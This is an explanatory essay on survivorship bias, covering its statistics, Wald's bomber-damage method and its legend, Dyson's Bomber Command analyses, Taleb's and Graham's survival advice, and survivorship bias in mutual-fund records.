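# Survivorship bias and the advice to aim for survival: when the lesson holds and when it misleads

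## What is survivorship bias, and what does the advice to aim for survival claim?

Survivorship bias is the error that arises when failed cases are missing from the data and their absence is related to what someone is trying to measure. A person who judges a trade by the firms still in it, or a diet by the people still on it, overlooks the firms that left and the people who quit. The bias occurs in finance, medicine, history and engineering, and statisticians have ways of working around it. In the Second World War, for example, Abraham Wald used the damage on returning bombers to estimate where a hit was most dangerous. Some people also draw a lesson about how to act. They reason that because only survivors are left to count, one should aim to survive.

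In survivorship bias, the starting group is everyone or everything that began, including those that later failed or vanished. The selection rule is whatever decides which members of that group an observer still gets to see, and it need not be death or bankruptcy itself. For example, a 1987 study of cats that had survived falls reported that those falling from above six storeys had lighter injuries than those falling from lower down. One explanation was that a cat reaches its top speed after about five storeys and then relaxes. In 1996 the newspaper column *The Straight Dope* suggested another, which is that people seldom take a dead cat to the vet. On this account, the starting group is all the cats that fell, and the selection rule is that a cat must seem likely enough to live for someone to take it to the vet. If longer falls kill more cats, more of the worst injuries from those falls go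 unrecorded, which makes the injuries from long falls look lighter than they are.

Missing failures do not always do harm, and a little algebra shows when they do. Let X be the quantity of interest, and let S equal 1 for a member of the starting group that survives and 0 for one that fails. Then

$$E[X \mid S=1] - E[X] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,S)}{P(S=1)}$$

The left side is the bias, which is the average of X among survivors minus its average over the whole starting group. The right side is the covariance of X with survival (positive when survivors tend to have more of X than the rest) divided by the share that survives. If the covariance is zero, the bias is zero even when nine-tenths of the group has vanished, though a smaller sample will be noisier. The same sample can therefore be sound for one question and useless for another. Suppose a bad winter closes half the shops in a town. The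 closures will hardly affect the average height of the remaining shopkeepers, unless height is related to whether a shop survives. But the remaining shopkeepers' average profit over the winter will be far higher than the average for all the shops, because the less profitable ones were more likely to close.

Zero covariance keeps only the average free of bias. If the worst firms go bankrupt and larger rivals buy the best ones, both groups leave the sample, and the spread among the remaining firms will look too narrow even if the average is right. A comparison between two groups is biased only if the selection rule biases one group more than the other, because equal biases cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

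Survivorship bias appears in an ancient story about Diagoras of Melos, a Greek poet of the fifth century BC who was remembered in antiquity as an atheist. Someone showed him pictures of people who had escaped shipwreck, as proof that the gods look after human beings. Diagoras replied that there were no pictures of the people lost at sea, who were far more numerous. Francis Bacon retold the story in the *Novum Organum* of 1620 without naming Diagoras. In his version, the pictures show men who made vows to the gods and fulfilled them once they were safe, and the visitor asks about those who drowned after making their vows.

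Bacon took the story as a lesson about stubbornness, since a mind that has adopted an opinion neglects the instances against it or explains them away. But the temple displayed only survivors' pictures, so there were no contrary instances to neglect, and even a perfectly fair-minded visitor would have been misled. The reply is also incomplete. To find out whether vows help, one needs to count the saved and the drowned, both among those who vowed and among those who did not. The pictures show the saved who vowed, and the reply asks about the drowned who vowed, but this still leaves out the sailors who never vowed.

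### Two policies and a thousand firms

Suppose 1,000 firms each start with $100. Half follow a safe policy that returns 5 per cent and never fails. The other half follow a bold policy that returns 40 per cent half the time and loses everything half the time. After one round, 750 firms remain, and among them the bold policy appears to return 35 percentage points more than the safe one. Anyone who profiles the 250 most profitable firms will find that they all followed the bold policy.

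The 500 bold firms, including those that failed, began with $50,000 between them. Of these, 250 ended with $140 each and the rest with nothing, for a total of $35,000, a loss of 30 per cent. Across all the firms that tried it, the bold policy therefore did 35 points worse than the safe one. It is a coincidence that this gap is the same size as the gap among survivors. In the formula above, the covariance for the bold group is 35 points and the survival rate is one half, so the survivors overstate the policy's return by 70 points. The safe group has no failures and so no bias, which means that comparing survivors misstates the difference between the policies by the full 70 points. Across the whole industry, the 750 survivors gained nearly 17 per cent on average, while the 1,000 founders together lost 12.5 per cent.

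So far, the remedy is just to find the missing firms. In the next case, the only change is that the bold policy triples the money when it works.

| | Safe policy | Bold policy, gaining 40% when it works | Bold policy, tripling the money when it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms surviving, out of 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Average return among survivors | 5% | 40% | 200% |
| Average return over all 500 | 5% | −30% | 50% |

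The survivors' average still overstates the bold policy's return, by 150 points, but it now ranks the two policies in the same order as the full record does. If the bold policy gains r per cent when it works, its average return over the whole group is r/2 − 50 per cent, which exceeds the other policy's 5 per cent once r passes 110. When r is between 5 and 110, anyone who compares only survivors will therefore choose the policy with the lower average return. Above 110 they will choose the better policy, but still without having counted the failures.

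Half the bold firms fail in both versions, so the safe policy has more survivors, 500 to 250, however much the bold survivors earn. The average return, however, now favours the bold policy by 45 percentage points. More data will not resolve this disagreement, because the table already includes every failure and one figure measures survival while the other measures average return. An investor with an equal stake in all 500 bold firms makes 50 per cent. An owner with everything in one of them has an even chance of tripling the money or losing it all, and faces worse odds if they have to risk the whole sum again next year.

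### The advice and its advocates

In its shortest form, the advice is to learn from those who endured and also to become something that endures. Its advocates present this as the deeper lesson of survivorship bias. But correcting a biased sample changes what we should believe about a policy, while the advice is about what we should do, so it also needs a premise about what survival is worth or what it brings. Its two best-known advocates supply quite different premises.

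Nassim Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, a book on the mathematics of extreme events, describes decision theory as a matter of "getting out of trouble and ensuring survival" rather than understanding the world. The book's central image, the absorbing barrier, comes from Taleb's earlier work as an options trader. An absorbing barrier is a state that a process can enter but never leave. A trader who goes bust, for example, loses all past profits and cannot trade again. Ruin here means a loss from which one cannot continue, such as bankruptcy or death.

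Taleb defines rationality in terms of survival. In a passage from *Skin in the Game* that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, Taleb says that only actions can be rational, not beliefs, and that anything that hinders the survival of a person, a tribe or some larger whole is "to me, irrational". An entry in *Opacity*, his online notebook, similarly describes as rational anything that allows "those things that are supposed to survive, to survive", which implies that not everything is supposed to survive.

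The other premise is about money and comes from the startup world. Paul Graham (2007) gave the talk *How Not to Die* to founders whom the investment firm Y Combinator had just funded, at the last dinner of their summer. He had told a reporter that about a third of the firm's companies would succeed, but privately he hoped for half. If half succeeded, he pointed out, half the people in the room would get rich and the other half would get nothing. He concluded, "If you can just avoid dying, you get rich." He admitted that this sounds like a joke, but he considered it a fair description of the typical startup, including his own, Viaweb.

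Graham had seen about ten companies fail over five rounds of funding. The official reason was always that the money ran out or an essential founder left, but he thought the underlying cause was usually that the founders had lost heart. Up to then, every company that had sent no news for a couple of months and then failed to answer an email had gone on to fail. Much of the talk follows from this view of failure. He tells founders to stay in regular contact, take on no other projects, keep out of graduate school, expect disasters and not give up. He even guessed, insisting he was serious, that the success rate would reach 90 per cent if every founder had appeared in *Newsweek* as a future billionaire, as one of his had, because none of them could then bear the humiliation of quitting.

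In terms of the thousand firms, Graham's listeners had all chosen the bold policy already, and he was not advising them to switch to the safe one. He claimed that the failure rate of one half was not fixed, because many of those who fail are people who stop. He also said he was assuming that his listeners were clever and working on promising ideas, which left only the third ingredient, persistence, in doubt.

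### Three readings

"Aim for survival" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

Treating survival as a constraint means first ruling out every policy with an unacceptable chance of ruin, then choosing the best of the rest by other standards. Taleb usually takes this position on practical questions. In *Skin in the Game*, a talk at Google, Taleb (2019) told a listener who wanted portfolio tips that "survival comes first and everything else later", and added that one may take all the risks one likes provided one is still there tomorrow. Once a policy meets the constraint, an even higher chance of survival is no further reason to choose it.

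The requirement to avoid ruin can be more or less strict, and the strictest version applies only to a narrow set of decisions. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so that no finite benefit can outweigh even a small probability of it. Any action that can end in ruin must therefore be refused, or altered until it no longer can. But they reserve this rule for public policy and for harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone. They generally leave individuals free to risk everything they own if they prefer to. This is much more permissive than calling anything that hinders one's own survival irrational, and a reader who knows only the slogan could attribute either view to Taleb. In the example, any limit on the chance of ruin below one half excludes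 both versions of the bold policy. If the limit is above one half, the bold policy is allowed and the choice depends on the average return, which favours the safe policy when success pays 40 per cent and the bold one when success triples the money.

Treating survival as the objective means choosing the policy with the highest chance of surviving, whatever else it yields. The safe policy wins in both versions of the example, however large the bold policy's payoff. A third policy that tripled the money 99 times in 100 and failed once would also lose to the safe one. Graham's talk comes closest to this reading, since he tells founders to concentrate on not dying and let the rest follow, though he wants survival for what it leads to. The advice depends on survivors getting rich, and in his arithmetic they do. Half the companies die and the other half make their founders rich, so his arithmetic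 leaves out companies that carry on for years and earn their owners very little.

When survival is used as a test, the fact that a policy or its users have lasted counts as evidence that the policy is good. Taleb's favourite case is the Lindy effect, named after a New York restaurant where actors noticed that a play that had run for 200 days could expect to run for about 200 more, and one that had run for 1,000 days another 1,000. At Google, he applied this to writing, advising authors who want readers in twenty years to write what someone could have read with interest twenty years ago. He granted that the effect holds only in some domains. In the notebook, he applies it to psychology, surmising that a finding with no antecedent in the classics will fail to replicate or to hold outside the experiment. To show that the right attitude to ruin works in practice, he cites risk takers who are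 still around, among them Warren Buffett and Goldman Sachs, which was then 149 years old (he mentions its 2009 bailout).

In the weak form of the test, any firm that survives passes, so all 750 remaining firms pass, including the 250 bold ones. The stronger form scores each policy by the share of its users who survived, which is 100 per cent for the safe policy and 50 per cent for the bold one, but calculating those shares requires data on the starting group. For someone who meets a single survivor and knows only how the example was set up, survival is still modest evidence of a safe policy, because two-thirds of the survivors were safe, compared with half of the firms that started. Survival is not evidence of a more profitable policy when the bold policy triples the money.

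Under all three readings, it is also unclear whose survival is at stake. Graham told founders to give up their own fallback options for the company's sake. A place in graduate school protects the founder who holds it, but he called it "a huge predictor of death" for the startup. Taleb wants individuals to survive, but he told the audience at Google that an economy needs a high bankruptcy rate and that it is best for corporations to fail and be replaced, since the people in them do not die with the firm.

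## What can be worked out from the survivors alone?

Judging a policy by its survival rate requires a count of everyone who tried it, and sometimes the failures cannot be observed. In the Second World War, analysts could not examine the bombers that went down over Germany, so they had to work from the damage on the aircraft that came home. They learned a good deal about the lost aircraft, but only by adding facts that did not come from the survivors.

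### The bullet-hole story and the record

Abraham Wald was a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group, a wartime unit at Columbia University. In the popular story, American officers bring him a record of the bullet holes in bombers that have returned from Europe. The holes are dense on the fuselage and sparse on the engines, so the officers plan to armour the fuselage. Wald tells them to armour the engines, because the aircraft hit there are the ones that did not come back. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, in *How not to be wrong*, adds that this advice was "quickly put into effect" and that the military still followed it in Korea and Vietnam.

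Very little of this is documented. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, traced the evidence to Wald's own memoranda and a few remarks by W. Allen Wallis, who had directed the group. Wallis's 1980 memoir briefly mentions work on aircraft vulnerability twice, but does not connect it with Wald. In a later reply to comments on the memoir, Wallis recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning aircraft. He wrote that Wald had assumed "on good evidence" that hits in combat fell evenly over the aircraft, and had worked out from this how vulnerable each part was. This recollection supports the main part of the story, though Wallis wrote it more than thirty years after the war. He does not mention any advice to the officers or any armour that they moved.

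The memoranda survived by luck. Wallis found them in a box of old papers when he was moving house and gave the box to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who published eight of them in 1980, thirty years after Wald's death, as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. They are very technical and contain no orders about armour. The nearest thing is a remark on the last page that such results "can be used as guides for locating protective armor". DePoy wrote in his covering note that analysts had applied the method to data from Korea and Vietnam, which may be where that part of the legend comes from. If so, the legend turned a method of calculation that was still used after the war into a rule about where to put armour.

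The memoranda do not contain the famous bullet holes either. Where Wald breaks the damage down by part of the aircraft, he calls the data hypothetical. In *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, Liu traced the well-known picture of an aircraft covered in red dots to a drawing that a contributor added to Wikimedia in 2016. Liu also noticed that some of the dots cover tanks that the Luftwaffe had identified as especially vulnerable.

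### Wald's calculation

Wald first asked how to estimate an aircraft's chance of surviving a hit when we can inspect only the aircraft that returned. In his first example, 400 aircraft go on a mission and 380 return. Of those, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five.

The trick is to imagine the same battle fought with dummy bullets. Every aircraft would then come home, carrying all the hits that the enemy's aim would have given it. Let b₁ be the share of the 400 that would come home with one hit, b₂ the share with two, and so on. Now put the real bullets back, and let q be the chance of surviving any single hit. An aircraft due to take two hits has to survive both, with probability q², so the share that really returns with two hits is a₂ = b₂q². In general aᵢ = bᵢqⁱ, and therefore bᵢ = aᵢ/qⁱ. If only enemy fire brings aircraft down, every aircraft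 without a hit returns, so b₀ = a₀. The b's cover the whole force and must add up to 1, which gives

$$\frac{a_1}{q}+\frac{a_2}{q^2}+\dots+\frac{a_n}{q^n}=1-a_0$$

The equation contains only one unknown. With the figures from the example it becomes

$$\frac{0.08}{q}+\frac{0.05}{q^2}+\frac{0.01}{q^3}+\frac{0.005}{q^4}+\frac{0.005}{q^5}=0.20$$

The left side falls steadily as q rises, so only one value between 0 and 1 satisfies the equation. That value is about 0.851, so roughly 15 hits in 100 are fatal. Dividing the number of returning aircraft in each group by q raised to the number of hits then gives an estimate of how many of the 20 missing aircraft belong in that group.

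| Hits with dummy bullets | Aircraft that returned | Estimated number at the start | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Heavily damaged aircraft are rarer among the survivors than they were in the battle. More than half of the aircraft that would have taken five hits if they had stayed in the air were shot down, compared with 15 per cent of those that would have taken only one.

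The third decimal place of 0.851 means little for a force of this size. In a similar example with 500 aircraft, Wald put the 95 per cent confidence limits for q at 0.801 and 0.912, so anywhere from about 9 to 20 per cent of hits could be fatal.

The calculation also treats a fifth hit as no more dangerous than a first, although damage probably accumulates. If each hit has its own survival chance, the example has one equation and five unknowns, so it has no single solution, and Wald looked for limits instead. If each hit is at least as dangerous as the one before, the chance of surviving the first is at least 0.851, because any extra danger from later hits means that the first caused fewer of the losses. In another example, he assumed that the chance of surviving falls by between 10 and 20 per cent with each further hit. The chance of surviving the first hit then lies between 0.844 and 0.974,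 and the chance of surviving all five between 0.094 and 0.149. In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) sees this as an early form of what the economist Charles Manski later called partial identification, in which an analyst reports the whole range of answers that the data and the stated assumptions permit.

### Which parts were vulnerable

To compare parts of the aircraft, Wald needed one more set of figures, namely the share of all hits that strike each part, whether or not the aircraft gets home. He suggested working this out from the dispersion of the guns or by firing dummy bullets at an aircraft. In his example he simply assumed that each part takes hits in proportion to the area it presents to the enemy. The chance of surviving a hit on a given part is then

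$$q_{\text{part}}=\frac{\text{the part's share of hits on returning aircraft}}{\text{the part's share of all hits}}\times q$$

If a part has fewer hits on the returning aircraft than expected for its area, the aircraft that didn't return took the rest of those hits. In this example, 359 of 400 aircraft return with a total of 202 hits, and q is 0.85.

| Part | Share of area | Hits on returning aircraft | Share of those hits | Chance that a hit is fatal |
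|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 39 | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 54 | 27% | 2% |

In these invented figures, as in the legend, the fuselage has many holes and few hits there are fatal. But the figures do not support the slogan that armour goes where the bullet holes aren't. The fuel system has the fewest holes because it is small, and a hit there is only as dangerous as the average hit. The engines stand out only when their holes are compared with the number expected. On Wald's assumptions, engine hits account for about 70 per cent of the 41 losses. A part's share of the losses is a better guide to the value of armouring it than its count of holes or the danger of a single hit.

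The last memorandum also divides the hits by weapon. Wald's method estimates that a hit from an anti-aircraft shell has a 4.5 per cent chance of being fatal, against 17.5 per cent for a hit from a 20-millimetre cannon. Anyone inspecting the returning aircraft in the memorandum's example would take the shells for the main danger, because they made 294 of the 399 hits. The estimate for a cannon hit on an engine is 53 per cent, though it is based on seven holes.

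### What Wald had to know already

Data on the returning aircraft alone are not enough to work out how many set out. Suppose nobody recorded the size of the force in the first example, where 380 aircraft survived. If every hit is harmless, 380 set out. If q, the chance of surviving a hit, is 0.851, 400 did, and if q is 0.5, 592 did. The holes in the survivors are equally consistent with all three cases, so we cannot tell how dangerous a hit is without knowing how many aircraft set out. An air force routinely records that number, but someone studying successful restaurants or old family firms usually has no list of all the businesses that started.

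Wald also assumed that enemy fire caused every loss. As Casselman points out, all the missing aircraft could in principle have run out of fuel. Suppose that half of the 20 broke down or ran out of fuel without being hit. Only 10 losses then enter the equation, and the chance that a hit is fatal drops from 15 to about 8.5 per cent. An analyst who overlooks other causes of failure will exaggerate the danger of the one being studied.

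The assumption about where hits fall matters most in deciding where to add armour, and it cannot be tested from the survivors alone. Wald gave the extreme case of an aircraft with two areas, where every hole on the returning aircraft is in the first. This could mean that the enemy never hits the second area or that every hit there is fatal. The holes would look the same either way, but armour on the second area would be wasted weight if the enemy never hits it.

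Hush-Kit's *Everything you’ve been told about the ‘Chickenpox bomber’ is wrong, here’s why* (2024) disputes the popular story on this point, arguing that fighter pilots knew the engines and cockpit mattered most and did not fire at random. If so, Wald's figures would be wrong, but his conclusion about engines would be stronger. If 40 per cent of all hits struck the engines, instead of 27, even more engine hits would be missing from the survivors than he supposed, and the chance that an engine hit is fatal would rise from 39 to 59 per cent. But if only 19 per cent did, an engine hit would be no more dangerous than any other, and his conclusion would fail. For cases where the spread of hits is unknown, Wald calculated an upper limit on the danger of a hit to one part by assuming that hits there caused every loss. This limit may be too high to be useful for a part that is small or rarely hit.

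### Asking the veterans

The physicist Freeman Dyson joined the Operational Research Section of the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command in July 1943. He recalled in *A Failure of Intelligence* (2006) that the Command usually lost about 5 per cent of its bombers on each operation. Only about a quarter of crews completed a tour of 30 operations, which is what a constant loss rate of 4.5 per cent would produce. The Command told crews that their chances would improve after the first few operations. The crews believed this, and it was important for morale.

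Dyson tested the claim with a method he had devised for judging MONICA, a radar in the tail that squealed over the intercom when another aircraft came up close behind. The Command had fitted it mostly to Halifax bombers, which tended to have higher losses than Lancasters, but it also tended to send Halifaxes on less dangerous operations. Comparing all the bombers that had MONICA with all those that did not would have mixed the radar's effect with those of the aircraft and the target. Dyson therefore compared bombers with and without MONICA separately for each type of aircraft and each operation, such as Halifaxes over Bremen on one night and Lancasters over Berlin on another.

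To test the effect of experience, Dyson again compared crews within each operation. Suppose that 100 bombers set out, 40 of them with experienced crews, and that 5 fail to return. If experience makes no difference, one would expect 2 of the 5 lost crews to be experienced. Dyson's method adds up the differences between the actual and expected numbers over many operations and checks whether the total is larger than chance would explain. Because the comparison starts from all the crews that took off, it includes those that were lost, and novices and veterans face the same defences on the same night.

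He found that experience did not reduce losses. The essay gives no figures for this comparison, so he could have missed a small benefit. The result is evidence against consistent differences between crews as well as against learning. If some crews had been consistently better than others, the weaker ones would have been lost early, and the experienced crews would have had lower losses even if nobody had learned anything. The Command never accepted the finding.

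A novice who asked a veteran of 25 operations how to survive would have been asking someone who very likely had firm opinions about how he had done it. Yet with a constant loss rate, about a quarter of crews would finish their tour whatever they believed, and many of the dead may have had the same routines. To judge whether a routine helped, one would also need to know how crews without it fared, as with the sailors' vows. What a crew did could still have mattered despite Dyson's result, because novices and veterans could have shared a useful or harmful habit.

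Dyson's superior, Reuben Smeed, thought the crews did share a harmful habit. They tried to keep out of the dense stream in which they were supposed to fly, even though it made it harder for German fighters to pick out any one bomber. They feared collisions, because on every flight in the stream they saw other bombers come alarmingly close, and they hardly ever saw a fighter. Dyson estimated the danger of collision by starting, like Wald, with damaged survivors. He counted seven collisions between heavy bombers over Germany that had ended without loss. He excluded an eighth incident, over Munich, after one of the pilots confessed that he and a friend had been staging a mock dogfight. Over England, where he could count both lethal and non-lethal collisions, there were three lethal ones for every non-lethal one. Applying that ratio to Germany gave 21 lethal collisions, or 42 bombers lost in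 about 60,000 flights.

This is a loss rate of 0.07 per cent, about one-seventieth of the usual total. The ratio might not have been exactly the same over Germany as over England, since a damaged bomber had further to fly home from Germany, while a crew over England was more willing to bail out and let the aircraft crash. These two errors would partly offset each other, and Dyson thought his estimate was right to within a factor of two. Even if the true rate was double his estimate, the crews had ranked the dangers in the wrong order, because they had judged by what they lived to see.

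Crews showed better judgment about the MONICA warning device, however. They usually switched it off because it gave so many false alarms, which surviving crews could observe for themselves. Dyson found that bombers carrying MONICA were no safer than the rest, but because the sets were so often off, his comparison could not show whether the warnings would have helped crews who heeded them.

About 1 per cent of the airmen shot down made their way home to England, and Smeed interviewed one or two of them each week. Most told him that they had never seen a fighter, and that their aircraft had fallen apart around them in a sudden burst of cannon fire. German night fighters were flying underneath the bombers and shooting upwards with guns mounted at an angle, a system called *Schräge Musik*, which Dyson's section did not discover until it was too late to counter. Dyson blamed himself for not taking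 more seriously his own result that experience did not protect crews. That result suggested that the main cause of the losses was probably something that gave even a skilled crew no chance to react, and the interviews supported the same conclusion.

Dyson and Smeed did draw one practical conclusion, that every bomber should lose two gun turrets and its crew should be cut from seven to five. The gunners rarely saw the fighters that killed them, and without the weight and drag of the turrets a bomber would fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend much less time over Germany. Even if just as many bombers had been lost, having two fewer people in each would have cut deaths by nearly 30 per cent. But the proposal went against what Dyson called the official mythology of gallant gunners defending their crewmates, and the head of the section never pressed it on the commander-in-chief, Sir Arthur Harris.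 Dyson believed it might have saved thousands of lives, but he had no trial to prove this, and his case depended on an estimate of how much safer the extra speed would make the bombers.

### Armour, weight and the mission

The turret proposal shows that defensive equipment can make an aircraft less safe, and so can armour. Ellenberg notes that armour makes an aircraft heavier, so it handles worse and burns more fuel, and that there must therefore be a best amount of it. Calculating that amount takes more than Wald's q. Suppose that, in his first example, armour raises the chance of surviving a hit from 0.85 to 0.90. Losses fall from 20 aircraft to about 14. But if the extra weight slows the bombers so much that 29 per cent of them take hits instead of 20 per cent, with the hits spread among them as before, losses return to about 20.

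Even the amount of armour that minimises losses need not be the best amount, because every ton of it takes the place of a ton of fuel or bombs. Bomber Command could have brought its losses to zero by leaving its aircraft on the ground, but then it would have bombed nothing. The loss rate worth accepting depended on what the flights achieved. Bomber Command lost 492 bombers and more than 3,000 aircrew in the 16 heavy attacks that Harris sent against Berlin between November 1943 and March 1944. According to Dyson, the city's industrial production kept rising over those months.

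## How much do missing failures distort the record of funds and stock markets?

Someone comparing mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares, may see only the funds still on sale. Funds disappear mainly through liquidation or merger. In a liquidation, the management company sells the fund's holdings and pays the cash to its investors. In a merger, it folds the fund into another one, and the investors receive shares in the fund that remains. Neither event necessarily ruins the investors, who keep whatever is left of their money. But a database that lists only current funds omits the dead fund's returns for every year it existed.

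Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), collected returns for all 2,071 diversified American share funds they could trace between 1962 and 1995, including those that later disappeared. By the end of the period, 417 had merged, 258 had liquidated and another 50 had left the data for other reasons. On average, 3.6 per cent of funds disappeared each year. Before they disappeared, these funds returned about 4 percentage points a year less than the survivors.

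The bias in a simple average of fund records is the share of funds missing multiplied by the gap between the surviving funds and the missing ones. Here 35 per cent were missing and the gap was 0.36 points a month, so leaving them out overstates the average by about 1.5 points a year. This method gives every fund equal weight, however briefly it existed. Averaging the funds operating in each year, and then averaging the years, gives short-lived funds less weight and reduces the overstatement to about 1 point.

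However, the surviving funds were not worth buying as a group. Carhart and colleagues also estimated each group's alpha, its return beyond what its exposure to known risks would earn. The survivors' alpha was −0.07 per cent a month, or about −0.8 per cent a year. They did better than the funds that vanished, but worse than expected for the risks they took.

Elton, Gruber and Blake measured the bias differently in 1996. They followed funds listed in a 1977 directory with more than $15 million in assets from 1976 to 1993, keeping each fund's returns up to the date of any merger. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, gives their estimates as 0.71 to 0.91 percentage points a year. Only 2.3 per cent of their funds vanished each year. Carhart and colleagues attribute this lower rate to the study's design, which added no new funds and so covered only funds that had already lasted some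 time.

Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* covers a later period, from 1991 to June 2020, in which 2,545 actively managed American share funds vanished and 1,557 survived. (Active managers choose investments to try to beat the market.) The median alpha was −0.84 per cent a year among survivors and −1.44 per cent among all funds, so counting only survivors overstated the median by 0.60 percentage points. It overstated the mean by twice as much, because some of the vanished funds had done terribly. The worst 1 per cent of survivors had alphas below about −5 per cent a year, compared with nearly −15 per cent for the worst 1 per cent of all funds.

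Among the survivors, 4.5 per cent had reliably positive alphas by the usual statistical test, compared with 2.4 per cent of all funds. Luck alone would have produced about 3.2 per cent. Counting only survivors would therefore have shown slightly more apparent winners than luck would explain, although the full record had slightly fewer. Dimensional sells its own funds, but its estimates of the bias are close to the academic ones.

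Hedge funds, private funds for wealthy investors and institutions, pose a harder problem because they can choose whether to report their returns. *Inference About Survivors* (Stambaugh, 2011) cites estimates that put the survivorship bias in their returns at roughly 2 to 3 percentage points a year.

### Why the bias grows with the length of the record

Carhart and colleagues built every possible sample of a given length from their 34 years of data. In each sample, they compared the funds that lasted until the end with all the funds that had operated during it.

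| Length of sample | Overstatement of average return, in points a year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.66 |
| 15 years | 0.85 |
| 20 years | 0.94 |
| 30 years | 1.04 |

The annual bias grows with the length of the sample because companies usually wait for several bad years before closing a fund. If they closed funds after a single bad year, the bias would be the same in a long sample as in a short one, since the figures are annual and do not add up the error over the years.

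For example, suppose a company starts eight funds whose managers have no skill. Each year, each fund is equally likely to beat its peers by 10 points or trail them by 10, and the company closes any fund that trails two years in a row. The table assumes that the eight funds have exactly the mix of results that chance would produce on average.

| Fund | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Outcome | Average over its life |
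|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +10 | +10 | Open | +10 |
| B | +10 | +10 | −10 | Open | +3.3 |
| C | +10 | −10 | +10 | Open | +3.3 |
| D | −10 | +10 | +10 | Open | +3.3 |
| E | −10 | +10 | −10 | Open | −3.3 |
| F | +10 | −10 | −10 | Closed after year 3 | −3.3 |
| G | −10 | −10 | – | Closed after year 2 | −10 |
| H | −10 | −10 | – | Closed after year 2 | −10 |

The true average is zero in every year, but the five survivors average 6 points in year 2 and 2 points in year 3. A bad result in year 3 closes a fund only if year 2 was also bad. More of the bad results from year 2 are missing because a bad result that year closes a fund if either year 1 or year 3 was also bad. An average of the survivors' results is therefore 2 points too high if it covers only year 3, and 4 points too high if it covers years 2 and 3.

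In year 1 the survivors' average is again only 2 points, because a new fund has no earlier bad year to count against it. The bias could therefore shrink in the longest samples of a very young industry. Carhart and colleagues found this effect negligible when they simulated the American industry.

They also found that a fund's returns in each of the previous five years helped to predict whether it would survive the next five, which fits the idea that companies close funds slowly. But as samples get longer, the bias grows faster in the data than in their simulations. When they assumed that companies judged funds on five years of returns, the bias rose from 0.20 points in one-year samples to 0.66 in thirty-year ones. In the data, it rose from 0.07 to 1.04. Companies evidently do something more complicated than apply a fixed cut-off when they decide which funds to close.

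### Winners, losers and the unlucky

Investors who choose funds by their past returns rely on persistence, the tendency of good or bad performance to continue. Missing funds can hide persistence. In the example, two of the survivors, D and E, trailed their peers in year 1 and beat them in year 2. Of the three survivors that did well in year 1, only two did well again. The results are pure chance, but losers appear to tend to recover because the two funds that lost in both years are missing.

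Missing funds can also make performance look persistent when it is not, as Brown, Goetzmann, Ibbotson and Ross showed in 1992. Suppose, again without any skill, that half the funds gain or lose 20 points each year and the other half gain or lose 5, and that companies close any fund that trails by more than 10 points in a single year. Every volatile fund that survives two years must have gained 20 points in both, so it will rank above all the steady funds twice in a row and its manager will look skilled.

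To find out which effect was stronger in practice, Carhart and colleagues sorted funds into ten groups by their alpha over the previous three years and tracked each group for another year. In the full sample, the top group's alpha in that year was 0.36 percentage points a month higher than the bottom group's. Among funds that lasted until 1995, the gap was only 0.18 points, so leaving out the missing funds hid half of the persistence in performance. Past returns were still more useful for avoiding bad funds than for finding good ones, because almost all of the persistence was in poor performance. In the full sample, the top group's later alpha was about zero, while the bottom group's was −0.36 per cent a month.

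Including closed funds corrects the bias from counting only survivors, but it can introduce an error in the other direction. In the example, averaging each fund's results over its own life and then averaging across the eight funds gives −0.8 points, even though all the managers are equally skilled. Funds G and H closed after two unlucky years and had no chance to recover, so their averages stay at −10. A fund that starts with two lucky years stays open, so its luck has more years to even out. Linnainmaa calls this reverse survivorship bias.

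Pooling the funds' yearly results removes the error, because the eight funds had 22 fund-years in total, 11 good and 11 bad. Reverse survivorship bias matters when someone judges managers' ability from the average of each fund's own record, but it does not distort an estimate of what investors earned by holding equal amounts of every fund.

To measure the bias, Linnainmaa modelled investors who start with an expectation about a fund's alpha and revise it after each month's return. Because they know that returns are partly luck, their estimate always lies between that starting expectation and the fund's record. A fund closes when their estimate falls low enough, and by then its record is even worse than the estimate.

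In his 2010 draft, Linnainmaa put the bias at 0.76 to 0.85 points a year, but the published estimates were lower. Larocco (2013), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias (Digest Summary)*, reports 0.43 points from the model and 0.46 to 0.62 from a separate regression method. The number of skilled managers is much less certain. In the draft, practically no fund had a true alpha above 2 per cent a year after adjusting for four kinds of risk. Linnainmaa (2013), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, put that share at about 12 per cent. In both versions, most funds have negative alphas after fees, though not as negative as their records suggest.

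Stambaugh argues that an investor who subtracts the average survivorship bias from a single surviving fund's return usually judges the fund too harshly. In one simulation, he gave each asset a true return chosen at random from a wide range, and kept only those whose total return over ten years was better than −10 per cent. Among survivors with a true return of 5 per cent, the recorded return averaged 6.3 per cent because of survivorship bias. But among survivors with a recorded return of 5 per cent, the true return also averaged 5 per cent. Anyone who knows a fund's record can already see that it did well enough to survive, so learning that it survived gives them no more information about its true return.

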